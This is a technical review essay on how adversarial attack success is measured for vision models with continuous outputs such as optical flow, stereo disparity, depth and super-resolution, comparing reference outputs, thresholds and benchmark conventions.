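# Measuring adversarial attack success on vision models with continuous outputs

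## Why continuous outputs have no built-in point of failure

An adversarial attack is a small change to the input of a trained model, computed to make the output wrong. Research on these attacks developed around image classifiers, and most of its vocabulary still comes from there. But many vision models return a motion vector, a distance or a colour for every pixel instead of a class label, so an attacker has to decide what counts as success before measuring it. Researchers define success differently, so the same attack on the same model can be a success by one paper's measure and a failure by another's.

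### The rule for classifiers

A classifier f computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. Let x be the image, y its correct label and δ the change that the attacker adds. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, which describes a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, call δ a successful perturbation if it stays within the allowed size and

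arg max f(x+δ) ≠ y.

An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails on each test image, so the result for a whole test set is a count. The usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still gets right under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so published figures are upper bounds that stronger attacks could lower. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that was right on 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of attacked ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 later models under the same limit on the perturbation, and the best of them reaches 75.28% robust accuracy. That figure comes from a different and broader set of attacks, but it is still easy to compare with the 45.8% because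 both are shares of test images and both count an attack as successful when the classifier gets the image wrong.

The rule works because picking the highest score discards information. Any perturbation shifts the scores, but the label changes only when a different score becomes the highest. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, added random noise of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255 to ImageNet photographs. The label changed on only 8 to 13% of them, depending on the network.

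A regression model, which outputs numbers on a continuous scale, lacks that last step. Its output is the shifting quantities themselves, so even noise too faint to see will alter it in some decimal place. This problem appears in *Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2020), which attacks stereo networks, models that estimate distance from a pair of images. The paper formally defines the attack's goal as f(x+δ) ≠ f(x). Plain random noise must satisfy that inequality almost everywhere, yet when tested it hardly changed the share of badly wrong pixels. A perturbation with the same maximum size, computed in a single step from the gradient of PSMNet, a 2018 network, raised that share from 3.27% to 97.33%. Both perturbations change the output, so distinguishing them requires deciding how large an error makes a pixel badly wrong.

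*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) states that regression tasks have "no natural margins". Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) describe a practical consequence in *CosPGD*. An earlier attack on semantic segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel, weights pixels differently depending on whether the model already gets them wrong. This weighting does not carry over to motion estimation or image restoration, because those tasks have "no absolute measure of correctness" by which to sort the pixels.

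Successful attacks can be counted again if a classifier is run on the regression model's output. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) studies models that enlarge images in a way that makes an object classifier mislabel them, and it reports an attack success rate alongside the usual image-quality figures. That rate also depends on the classifier. Against a more complex one, the attacks were less precise and tended to hide the original class instead of producing the intended wrong one.

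### Tasks and units

| Task | Input | Output at each pixel | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow | two successive video frames | horizontal and vertical motion (u, v) | pixels |
| Stereo disparity | left and right image of a calibrated pair | horizontal shift of the scene point between the two images | pixels |
| Monocular depth | one image | distance to the scene | usually metres |
| Image restoration | a blurred, noisy or low-resolution image | colour in the deblurred, denoised or enlarged image | colour value |

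Disparity and depth give the same information in different units, since depth equals focal length times the distance between the cameras, divided by disparity. A one-pixel change in disparity therefore corresponds to a larger change in depth the farther the object is from the cameras. Super-resolution models enlarge images, and some take a second, sharp image of similar content as a source of texture.

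For flow, the standard distance between two outputs a and b is the end-point error (EPE), which some papers write as AEE. It is the length of the difference between two flow vectors, averaged over the N pixels:

EPE(a, b) = (1/N) · Σᵢ √((uᵢ − uᵢ′)² + (vᵢ − vᵢ′)²)

Here (uᵢ, vᵢ) is a's vector at pixel i, and (uᵢ′, vᵢ′) is b's. If one output has a point moving 3 pixels right and 4 down, and the other has it standing still, the error at that pixel is 5 pixels. For disparity, which has a single component, EPE is the mean absolute difference.

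Restoration papers mostly use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR(a, b) = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE(a, b))

MAX is the largest possible colour value, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. A higher PSNR means the images are closer, and each drop of 10 dB means a tenfold rise in squared error. In *RefSR-Adv*, Dai and Jiang (2026) attacked super-resolution networks by altering only the second image, which supplies texture. The PSNR of one network, DATSR, fell from 27.76 to 17.12 dB. For a single image, a drop of that size means the squared error has grown between eleven- and twelvefold. That is a large increase, but neither formula contains a value at which an output stops being acceptable.

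### The budget and the search

The perturbation budget is the largest input change an attack may make, given as a norm and a bound ε. Under the L∞ norm, the bound applies to each colour value separately, max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. At the common setting of 8/255, each colour value in every pixel can change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. Under the L2 norm, the bound applies to the image as a whole, √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it across many.

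The same L2 bound allows a smaller change per colour value in a larger image. Croce and colleagues allow 0.5 on CIFAR images, which have 3,072 colour values. Spread evenly, that changes each value by about 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. A pair of frames from KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, has about 2.8 million colour values, so the same bound allows less than a tenth of a step for each. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, remove this dependence on image size by multiplying ε by the square root of the number of colour values. Patch attacks are instead limited by area, and may change a small region completely but nothing outside it.

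RobustBench's bounds are supposed to be small enough to leave the correct label unchanged. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) nevertheless calls 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors find nearly all the images that RobustBench's attacks alter at that setting. The bound gives even less assurance for continuous outputs such as optical flow, because researchers dispute whether the annotated flow is still correct after the frames change.

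In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. An untargeted attack pushes the attacked prediction f(x+δ), the model's output on the perturbed input, away from where it should be, in any direction. A targeted attack pushes it towards a particular wrong output, called the target output. For example, a targeted attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) moves selected objects to a preset depth and tries to leave the rest of the scene unchanged. *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (2021) explains that most earlier attacks on regression models were untargeted because a regression model has infinitely many possible outputs, while a classifier has a finite list of labels to target.

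The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an L∞ budget it runs as follows.

1. Add random noise within the budget to the unaltered image.
2. Run the model on the altered image, compute a loss between its prediction and the chosen reference, and compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every colour value of the input.
3. Shift each colour value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, or lowers it if the attack is targeted.
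4. Clip the result back into the budget and the valid colour range, then return to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over.

Dai and Jiang ran 50 such rounds at 8/255. Against a classifier, the loss in step 2 is a smooth proxy, and increasing it may or may not change the label. Against a regression model, the loss can be the same distance that the evaluator later reports. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets up the regression attack this way, as a search for the perturbation within the bound that moves the output furthest. The noise in step 1 also serves a purpose here that it does not serve against classifiers. If the loss is the squared distance from the clean prediction f(x), the model's output on the unaltered input, it has its minimum of zero at δ = 0. The gradient is therefore zero there, and the search needs the noise to move away from that point.

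### Why the first attackers invented their own measures

Attacks reached these tasks years after they reached classifiers. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, could still call the regression case "critical yet understudied". In the same year Mopuri and colleagues attacked monocular depth networks with a universal perturbation, that is, one perturbation optimised to work on many inputs. They remarked that "fooling" has a clear meaning for image recognition and an unclear one elsewhere, and proposed a generalised fooling rate:

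GFR(M) = (R − M(f(x+δ), f(x))) / R

M can be any performance metric that ranges from 0 to R. If M is classification accuracy, the formula gives the ordinary fooling rate. But the formula needs a metric with a known maximum, which EPE lacks. The result also depends on the metric used, as the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes for depth networks.

Attacks on optical flow followed in 2019, when Ranjan, Janai and colleagues pasted a small round pattern into both frames of KITTI scenes in *Attacking Optical Flow*. They defined a successful attack as one that changes the flow by more than "a large constant E", but they reported the average endpoint error (EPE) with and without the patch, plus the percentage increase. They optimized the patch to turn the flow vectors away from the network's own predictions on the clean frames, without using E or EPE. They used these predictions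 because KITTI had only 200 annotated training pairs, but the reported EPE is a distance from the annotations.

The percentage increase in error is not enough to determine whether an attack succeeded. With a patch covering 0.1% of the image, the endpoint error (EPE) of FlowNet2, a network from 2017, rose from 11.90 to 17.04 pixels, or 43%. The EPE of SpyNet, from the same year, rose from 20.26 to 20.59 pixels, or 2%. By that measure, the attack worked on FlowNet2 and failed on SpyNet. Yet FlowNet2 with the patch was still more accurate than SpyNet without it, so a user satisfied with SpyNet's ordinary output would have no reason to reject FlowNet2's attacked output.

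Attacks on stereo networks came in 2020 with Wong and colleagues. They were surprised that an attack could work, because where surfaces have enough texture, the two images determine the depth without guesswork. They used the KITTI benchmark's measure, which counts a pixel as wrong when its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. Newer work often reports the error itself, without a threshold. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) uses end-point error (EPE), and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the mean absolute and root-mean-square depth error as blur in the camera image increases. These figures measure the damage but don't define how much damage counts as a success.

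Schmalfuss and colleagues dropped the yes-or-no question for flow and asked how much an attack can achieve within a fixed budget. In general form, the score is

M(f(x+δ), r), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where M is now any distance between two outputs and r is the reference output, whatever the evaluator compares the attacked prediction with. An untargeted attack tries to make the score large. A targeted attack sets r to the target output and tries to make the score small.

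This expression leaves nearly every term unspecified. The score measures ground-truth error if r is the ground truth, and deviation if r is the clean prediction. Schmalfuss and colleagues call the deviation "adversarial robustness", although a larger value means a less robust model. Deciding whether an attack succeeded also requires a threshold. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires the output of a regression network to move by at least θ, and *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which deals with brain signals, requires a move of at least t, but both definitions take the constant as an extra input. In a targeted attack, someone has to choose the target, and some targets are much closer to the clean prediction than others. The distance M can average errors over the image or count the pixels whose error exceeds a limit. The δ in the formula is whichever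 perturbation the search found, so a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. The raw scores also lack a common scale for comparing models or tasks. For example, FlowNet2's additional 5.14 pixels of error cannot be compared with DATSR's loss of 10.64 decibels.

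## The reference output: ground truth or the model's own clean prediction

An evaluator who attacks a flow or stereo network has the clean prediction f(x), the attacked prediction f(x+δ) and, if the images are annotated, the ground truth y. The evaluator can compare f(x+δ) with either f(x) or y, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same attack succeeded.

### Three scores and how far apart they can be

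With M again standing for a distance such as EPE, the quantities to compare are:

- Clean error: E₀ = M(f(x), y)
- Ground-truth error under attack: E = M(f(x+δ), y)
- Deviation: D = M(f(x+δ), f(x))

Some papers also report the increase in ground-truth error, ΔE = E − E₀, which is negative when the perturbation makes the output more accurate.

Take a single pixel with a true disparity of 10 and a clean prediction of 12, so that E₀ = 2.

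| Attacked prediction | Ground-truth error E | Increase ΔE | Deviation D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 14 | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If the true value is 10 and the model's clean prediction is 12, an attack that moves the prediction to 10 eliminates the error, while one that moves it to 14 doubles the error. Both outputs deviate from the clean prediction by 2. An attack that moves the prediction to 8 produces a larger deviation, 4, but leaves the absolute error at 2.

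The triangle inequality limits how far the scores can disagree:

|E − E₀| ≤ D ≤ E + E₀

The left half means that the error cannot change by more than the output has moved. Rearranging gives |D − E| ≤ E₀, so deviation and ground-truth error differ by at most the clean error. The gap between deviation and the increase in error, D − ΔE, lies between 0 and 2E₀, and the first two rows of the table are at the two ends of that range. The bounds hold for EPE and mean absolute disparity error if all the averages cover the same pixels, but they fail for outlier rates. If the clean prediction is 0.8 pixels too high and the attacked one is 0.8 pixels too low, neither is an outlier against the truth at a threshold of 1 pixel. The two predictions differ by 1.6 pixels, however, so the pixel is an outlier when the attacked prediction is compared with the clean one.

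When the damage is much larger than the clean error, the choice of reference hardly matters. *DISPBENCH* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a robustness benchmark for stereo networks, reports that image noise raised the mean disparity error from single-digit values on clean images to as much as 100 pixels. The deviation from the clean prediction must then be within 10 pixels of the error against ground truth.

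The choice of reference matters when the damage to the prediction is about as large as the clean error. In *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured both deviation and the increase in error for 33 versions of flow models under fog, noise, compression and other ordinary image corruptions. These corruptions aren't adversarial, but both measures are calculated the same way for attacks. Two of the networks, CRAFT and CSFlow (both from 2022), scored as follows in fog after fine-tuning on KITTI driving scenes. All values are in pixels, and the error in fog is the clean error plus the increase.

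| | CRAFT | CSFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Error in fog | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Increase in error | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Deviation | 4.0 | 2.3 |

In fog, CSFlow is more robust than CRAFT when measured by deviation from the clean prediction, but less robust when measured by the increase in error against ground truth. Their errors in fog are about the same. CRAFT was less accurate to begin with, so fog could move its output by 4 pixels without increasing its average error. Farnebäck's algorithm, a 2003 method with no learned weights, is a more extreme case, since Gaussian noise moved its output by 5.5 pixels but lowered its error by 1.3, from a clean error of 25.6.

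Some networks also became slightly more accurate on underexposed or pixelated frames. Yi and colleagues suspect that mild damage hides fine detail that the networks had wrongly learned to rely on.

The increase in error also has a weakness, because dividing by it exaggerates small differences when it is close to zero. To rank models over 20 corruptions, Yi and colleagues divide each model's score by that of RAFT, a network from 2020, under the same corruption. DPFlow, from 2025, ranks ninth of 14 by deviation and third by the increase. But underexposure raised RAFT's error by only 0.05 pixels, so a difference of 0.1 pixels on that corruption counts as much as a difference of several pixels on another. This may explain some of DPFlow's higher rank by the increase.

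### The case for the clean prediction

In 2022, Schmalfuss and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving the ground truth out of their robustness score. They expected accuracy and robustness to hinder each other, and a score that mixes the two would hide this conflict. They also argued that altering the frames changes the correct flow, and that the new correct flow is unknown when the perturbation is spread over the whole image.

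Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, extended this score from attacks on optical flow to ordinary corruptions and to stereo and scene flow, which is motion in three dimensions. Their benchmark applies 20 corruptions to Spring, a set of rendered stereo videos. They start from the Lipschitz quotient, which divides the change in the output by the change in the input:

L = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

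Here x′ is the corrupted image. They then drop the denominator because they tuned all the corruptions to alter the images by a similar amount, leaving only the deviation. In an attack, the perturbation budget serves the same purpose as the denominator, since every model faces the same limit.

"Similar amount" is a loose description. Oei and colleagues matched the corruptions by SSIM, an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images, but they allowed values as low as 0.2 for noise and kept the other corruptions at 0.7 or above. Their brightness corruption adds 0.39 to every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, while their Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115, so before clipping the two denominators differ more than threefold. This doesn't affect a comparison of two models under one corruption, because both have the same denominator, but an average over all 20 corruptions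 is no longer an average of Lipschitz quotients.

Deviation also needs no annotation. Yi and colleagues built one of their two test sets from first-person GoPro video, which has no ground-truth flow, so deviation was the only one of the three scores they could compute on it.

### The case for ground truth

A model that returns the same flow field for every input is useless, but its deviation is zero under every possible attack. Oei and colleagues themselves call such a model "as robust as inaccurate" and cite it as a reason to publish robustness and accuracy side by side. This answers the objection as long as readers see both numbers, since deviation alone can make a model that ignores its input look robust.

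The choice of reference also depends on what the user needs to know. A vehicle that steers by estimated motion relies on the estimate being close to the real motion. It has no clean version of the current frame, so a shift away from the clean prediction matters only through its effect on the error against the real motion. Oei and colleagues accept that definitions based on ground truth are equally valid and may suit some uses better.

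In DISPBENCH, Agnihotri and colleagues compute EPE against the ground truth for clean images, corrupted images and untargeted attacks, and against the target output for targeted attacks. This gives the raw error E, from which a reader has to subtract the clean error to learn how much the attack added. Agnihotri and Keuper worked on both DISPBENCH and RobustSpring, so the same researchers have used both references for different purposes.

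*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025), the largest benchmark of attacks on optical flow, probably uses raw ground-truth error too. It tested 57 trained models on three datasets under nine attacks and 23 corruptions. In a comparison of benchmarks, Yi and colleagues list FlowBench as reporting neither the deviation nor the increase in error. DISPBENCH provides further evidence. It defines EPE in terms of a "predicted flow" and a "target flow vector" even though it concerns disparity, and its appendix acknowledges that its attack descriptions closely resemble FlowBench's, so the EPE definition may come from FlowBench as well. If so, FlowBench and Schmalfuss and colleagues report different quantities even for the same network, attack and budget, and their scores can differ by as much as the network's clean error.

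The choice of reference affects the attack as well as the score. The attacks in DISPBENCH increase the loss between the attacked prediction and the ground truth. In the one-pixel example, such an attack pushes the prediction from 12 towards 14, while an attack that maximises deviation from the clean prediction could equally push it to 10. An evaluator who uses one reference for the attack and the other for the score has therefore not searched for the largest value of that score.

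An attack on the ground-truth error can also start from the unaltered image, because the clean prediction is almost never exactly right. Single-step attacks such as FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) therefore don't need the initial random noise that an attack on the squared deviation does.

### Whether the correct answer survives the perturbation

Scoring an attacked prediction against the original annotation assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct answer. Most papers leave this assumption unstated, but Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state it in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*. Their defence shifts the input image by a few pixels in several directions, runs the network's encoder on each copy, and averages the features after undoing the shifts. When they test it on optical flow, they assume that the true flow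 stays the same during the attack.

Where annotations are missing, Lao and colleagues use the clean prediction f(x) in place of the ground truth y. The clean error is then zero by construction, so the ground-truth error, the increase in error and the deviation are all the same number. Results obtained this way are deviations, even if they are labelled "error".

Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how optical flow is defined. Oei and colleagues define it as the true three-dimensional motion of visible surfaces, projected into the image. Adding noise to an image file moves no surface, so the annotation remains correct under this definition. Schmalfuss and colleagues described flow in 2022 as the apparent motion of pixels between two frames. They doubt the ground truth because a perturbation changes the pixels and may therefore change their apparent motion. The choice of definition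 matters in practice once the perturbation is visible, but mostly not when it changes pixels by only a few brightness levels, because a person comparing the two frames would still match the same points.

Ranjan and colleagues pasted their patch at the same position in both frames. Such a patch has zero motion however the scene behind it moves, so they set the reference flow to zero at the patch and kept the original annotation everywhere else. The result is called a pseudo ground truth. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detection Defenses* that zero is the right answer in that area if the patch is an object in the image, but that if it is an attack on the image, a good defence should restore the motion of the scene it covers.

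They avoid the decision by leaving the patch area out of the score:

D_P = average of ‖f(x+δ)ᵢ − f(x)ᵢ‖ over all pixels i outside the patch P

Suppose a round patch 100 pixels across, which covers about 1.7% of a KITTI frame, hides a part of the scene that moves by 20 pixels. If the network correctly predicts no motion on the patch, this adds about 0.34 pixels to the deviation averaged over the full frame. Scheurer and colleagues measured a deviation of 0.33 pixels for RAFT outside the patch, so without the mask, about half of RAFT's score in this example would be a penalty for correctly predicting no motion on the patch.

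Zero flow is the correct answer only for a patch that stays still in the image. A poster on a wall, for example, moves across the image as the camera drives past. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) reports a test in which the patch moved with the static scene. For Robust FlowNetC, a network modified to resist patches, the worst-case error rose from 12.16 to 13.60 pixels with a patch 102 pixels wide, and from 12.11 to 14.57 with one 153 pixels wide. The paper calls the effect negligible, though the larger rise is 20%. It traces the rise to patches at the edge of the first frame that had left the image by the second, so part of the first frame had no counterpart to match.

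Falling snow or rain adds moving objects to the scene. At a pixel covered by a snowflake, the flake is the visible surface, so the annotated motion of the street behind it is no longer correct. Elastic distortion, which makes the image look as if seen through moving water, also changes the correct flow. If the distortion shifts a point 2 pixels to the right in the first frame and 3 pixels to the right in the second, the correct horizontal flow at that point increases by 1 pixel. The original annotation doesn't include this change, although someone who knew both distortions exactly could calculate it.

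Deviation partly shares this problem. Oei and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate model would score badly on snow and elastic distortion, because its output would follow the changed motion. Whether following that motion is a fault depends on the use. A driver-assistance system should ignore snowflakes, while film-editing software may need to track them.

For current models, the disputed share of the score is modest. Oei and colleagues recalculated the deviation after removing the pixels that rain or snow had altered. Rain altered about 90% of pixels, and removing them changed the scores by at most 5%. Snow altered about 60%, and removing them lowered the scores by at most 25%. The models were therefore making large errors on background that the weather had not altered, where the original ground truth still applies.

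### Scoring a model that has a defence

Scheurer and colleagues treat a network with an added defence as a new model, so they compare its output under attack with its own clean output. They tested two defences that look for regions with unusually strong brightness changes, on the assumption that adversarial patches contain such changes. LGS darkens the suspicious regions, and ILP fills them in with colours from their surroundings.

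Both defences also damage images that contain no patch. On clean KITTI frames, LGS raised RAFT's error from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels. RAFT's deviation under attack also rose, from 0.33 pixels without LGS to 1.46 with LGS and patches optimised to evade it. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that the defences harm both accuracy and robustness for every network they tested except FlowNetC, a 2015 network that is extremely sensitive to patches.

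The deviation rose because LGS measures brightness changes relative to the strongest ones in the image. Without a patch, it flags regions all over the frame and darkens parts of cars and buildings. When a patch has very strong contrast, LGS darkens the patch instead and leaves the rest of the scene intact. In one frame that Scheurer and colleagues show, the deviation is large because the clean prediction was poor, and the defended network's flow is much better over large areas with the patch than without it.

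Scheurer and colleagues confirmed the explanation with a checkerboard patch designed by hand and not optimised against the network. It moved the output of undefended RAFT by only 0.19 pixels but that of RAFT with LGS by 1.45, almost as much as the optimised patch did. When a patch improves the output, the ground-truth error falls, but the deviation from the clean prediction still counts as harm. Neither measure would be misleading here if reported with the clean error, which they do report. The clean errors alone support their finding that these defences are not worth using. The claim that patches hurt the defended networks more is true only in the sense that patches change their outputs more.

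### How accuracy relates to deviation

One argument for separating the two scores was the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Schmalfuss and colleagues found in 2022 among five flow networks published between 2017 and 2021. They allowed an average change of 0.5% of the colour range, aimed each attack at a flow of zero, and recorded the deviation. RAFT and GMA, the most accurate networks, deviated most. SpyNet was the least accurate and deviated least, with FlowNet2 and PWCNet in between. Universal perturbations, optimised separately for each network, produced the same pattern on KITTI, with deviations of 2.25 pixels for SpyNet, 3.52 for RAFT and 3.81 for GMA.

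The same study contains evidence that the trade-off depends on the kind of attack. Under the patch attack of Ranjan and colleagues, SpyNet deviated by 1.38 pixels and RAFT by 0.76, so the more accurate network was also more stable. Scheurer and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, with deviations of 1.48 pixels for SpyNet and 0.33 for RAFT. They attribute this to accurate networks recognising the patch as a motionless object and keeping its influence local.

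RobustSpring found a weak trend opposite to the trade-off. Among nine flow models under its non-adversarial corruptions, the more accurate ones tended to deviate less. SEA-RAFT, from 2024, had the lowest clean error (0.36 pixels) and the lowest average deviation (2.96), compared with 2.29 and 7.25 for PWCNet, from 2018. There were considerable exceptions. For example, SpyNet had by far the highest clean error (4.16 pixels) but deviated less than RAFT.

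Oei and colleagues attribute the difference from the attack study to the type of damage. Accurate models have to process fine detail, which noise-like attacks exploit. Ordinary noise also has this effect to some extent. Gaussian noise moved RAFT's output by 7.43 pixels and SpyNet's by 2.22. But weather dominates the average over all corruptions. For FlowNet2, the five weather corruptions make up about 87% of the total. Oei and colleagues report that in rain and snow, accurate models' errors stay around the particles, while other models' errors spread across the background.

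This explanation is plausible and fits the results with patches. The test with the removed rain pixels supports only part of it, since it shows that errors reach the background in general, and the scores barely changed for any of the models. SEA-RAFT's top position also calls for caution, because Oei and colleagues write that they used no model fine-tuned on Spring, but their list of trained models includes a Spring version of SEA-RAFT. Familiarity with the dataset could have improved both its accuracy and its stability, and with nine models, one such case visibly affects a weak trend.

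Accuracy and robustness do not have to trade off. By the triangle inequality, D ≤ E + E₀, so a model that is accurate on both the clean and the perturbed input cannot deviate much. An accurate model must vary only with input changes that alter the true motion, and noise does not alter it under Oei and colleagues' own definition of flow. Their argument that an accurate model varies with any change of input, and so is not robust, does not hold for noise. The trade-off seen in 2022 therefore reflects how those networks reached their accuracy, and training can shift it in either direction. When Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SEA-RAFT on clean KITTI frames, its clean error fell from 3.8 to 1.7 pixels. Its deviation under JPEG compression also fell, from 8.4 to 3.9, but its deviation under snow rose from 14.0 to 43.6.

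## Thresholds: how large a change counts as a success

An attack's result is a distance from the chosen reference output, and the evaluator needs a threshold θ, in the same unit as the output, to classify that distance as a success or a failure. The evaluator can leave θ out of the attack and measure how far the output can move, or build θ into the attack and look for the smallest perturbation that moves the output that far.

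### Fixed budget or fixed threshold

With the clean prediction as the reference, the fixed-budget formulation is

D_max(ε) = max M(f(x+δ), f(x)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and the fixed-threshold formulation is

ε_min(θ) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ with M(f(x+δ), f(x)) ≥ θ.

A fixed-budget attack gives the size of the output change for each image, such as 2.9 pixels. A fixed-threshold attack gives the size of the smallest perturbation found that makes the output change reach θ. The search sometimes finds no such perturbation, so the results also include a success rate.

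*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* gives a reason to prefer the fixed budget for regression. There is no class boundary to cross, so the attacker only needs to move the output as far as possible. Nguyen and Raff also fixed the budget, letting each normalised input feature change by up to 0.1, but they maximised the squared error from the ground truth. They compared models by their mean squared error under attack, which doesn't require the threshold θ.

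The two formulations are linked, since D_max(ε) reaches θ exactly when ε_min(θ) ≤ ε. For small perturbations, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* approximates f(x+δ) by f(x) + Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every input value. If the perturbation and the output shift are both measured with L2 norms, the largest shift is ε·s, where s is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector, so ε_min(θ) = θ/s. With s = 10, a budget of 0.1 moves the output by up to 1 unit, and moving it by 3 units takes a perturbation of 0.3. Networks are not linear over a whole budget, so in practice an evaluator has to search at each ε or θ of interest.

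*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack, a 2017 method for finding very small perturbations against classifiers, to a fixed threshold t. It minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · max(f(x) + t − f(x+δ), 0).

The second term adds a penalty until the output has risen by t, then drops to zero, so that the search only shrinks the perturbation from then on. A binary search sets the weight c. With t = 0.2, the attack succeeded on 99.94% of samples against a network that estimates drivers' drowsiness from brain signals, with an average perturbation size of 0.59. A simpler attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps succeeded almost as often, on 99.54% of samples, but its perturbations were about three times as large, averaging 1.73.

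The Carlini–Wagner version raised the network's mean output by 0.2002, from 0.3715 to 0.5717. That increase depends more on the choice of t than on any property of the network, because the attack's objective does not reward changes beyond 0.2. The mean deviation under a fixed-threshold attack is therefore a poor measure of how much damage is possible.

*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* also starts from a threshold, 0.5 radians of steering angle (about 30 degrees), but its attack does not really use it. The paper trains a network to add fog to road photographs, and the training loss includes the term

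θ − ‖N(foggy image) − N(clear image)‖,

where N is the steering model. Without the max(…, 0) of the Carlini–Wagner version, θ is a constant that drops out of the gradient, so training rewards ever larger deviations whatever its value. The paper nevertheless reports that θ = 0 gave much worse images than θ = 0.5. The printed loss can't explain this. Chance differences between training runs might, or code that departs from the formula.

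### Two attacks on ten images

Suppose attack A shifts the output by 2.9 pixels on each of ten images, while attack B shifts it by 0.5 pixels on eight of them and by 20 pixels on the other two.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean deviation | 2.9 px | 4.4 px |
| Median deviation | 2.9 px | 0.5 px |
| Success rate at θ = 1 px | 100% | 20% |
| Success rate at θ = 3 px | 0% | 20% |

Attack B is stronger by the mean, but attack A is stronger by the median. A succeeds far more often than B at a threshold of 1 pixel but never succeeds at 3 pixels. If an evaluator reports only one of these rows, that choice determines which attack appears stronger.

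A curve of the success rate against θ avoids this:

S(θ) = share of images with deviation ≥ θ

A's curve stays at 100% up to 2.9 pixels and then drops to zero. B's falls to 20% just above 0.5 pixels and stays there until 20. A is therefore the stronger attack for thresholds between 0.5 and 2.9 pixels, and B for those between 2.9 and 20. Readers can look up whichever threshold matters for their use. The area under each curve equals the attack's mean change, which for B is 0.5 × 100% + 19.5 × 20% = 4.4 pixels.

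A mean deviation doesn't show how many images have large deviations. In the fog study, retraining one steering model on foggy images cut its average deviation in fog from 1.81 to 0.17 radians, but the standard deviation was 0.4. With steering angles between −π and π, those two figures are consistent with fog still changing the predicted angle by 0.5 radians or more on anywhere from under 1% to about 30% of images.

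Drawing the curve requires a fixed-budget attack that maximises the deviation on each image separately. Increasing a deviation never lowers S at any θ, so one run is enough for the whole curve. The curve of a fixed-threshold attack is misleading because it drops sharply just beyond the t used in the attack. Universal perturbations are also harder to handle, since the same perturbation is applied to every image. If A and B were the only two available, an attacker who maximised the mean would pick B and miss that A succeeds on every image at 1 pixel.

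### Where a threshold can come from

The easiest choice is a threshold that a benchmark already uses, such as KITTI's 3 pixels and 5% of the true disparity. This makes results comparable with published ones, and the evaluator can't have picked the threshold to make a particular attack look good. But KITTI uses it to score ordinary accuracy, so an error that exceeds it isn't necessarily harmful. It also applies to single pixels, so the evaluator still has to decide what share of the pixels must be wrong before the attack on an image counts as a success.

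Another option is to set θ to the model's clean error. By the triangle inequality, a deviation below this threshold can at most double the error, and it is no larger than the mistakes users already tolerate. The brain-signal study instead used a threshold of 0.2 throughout. Its models' root-mean-square error was between 0.13 and 0.18 when the researchers trained and tested on the same person, but between 0.21 and 0.24 on a person new to the model. For new people, an attack could therefore count as a success while moving the output less than the model's typical error.

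If the threshold is a model's clean error, an attack has to change a less accurate model's output more to count as a success. CRAFT and CSFlow, the flow networks that Yi and colleagues tested in fog, had clean errors of 3.7 and 2.0 pixels. An attack that moved both outputs by 3 pixels would count as a success against CSFlow and a failure against CRAFT, only because CRAFT was less accurate before the attack.

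The output change caused by random noise of the same size as the attack sets a lower limit for θ. If noise moves the output as far as the attack does, the attacker has gained nothing from the optimisation. In the brain-signal study, noise about as large as the larger of the two attacks' perturbations did not reach the threshold of 0.2 in any of eight combinations of dataset, model and training method, so the threshold is above this lower limit.

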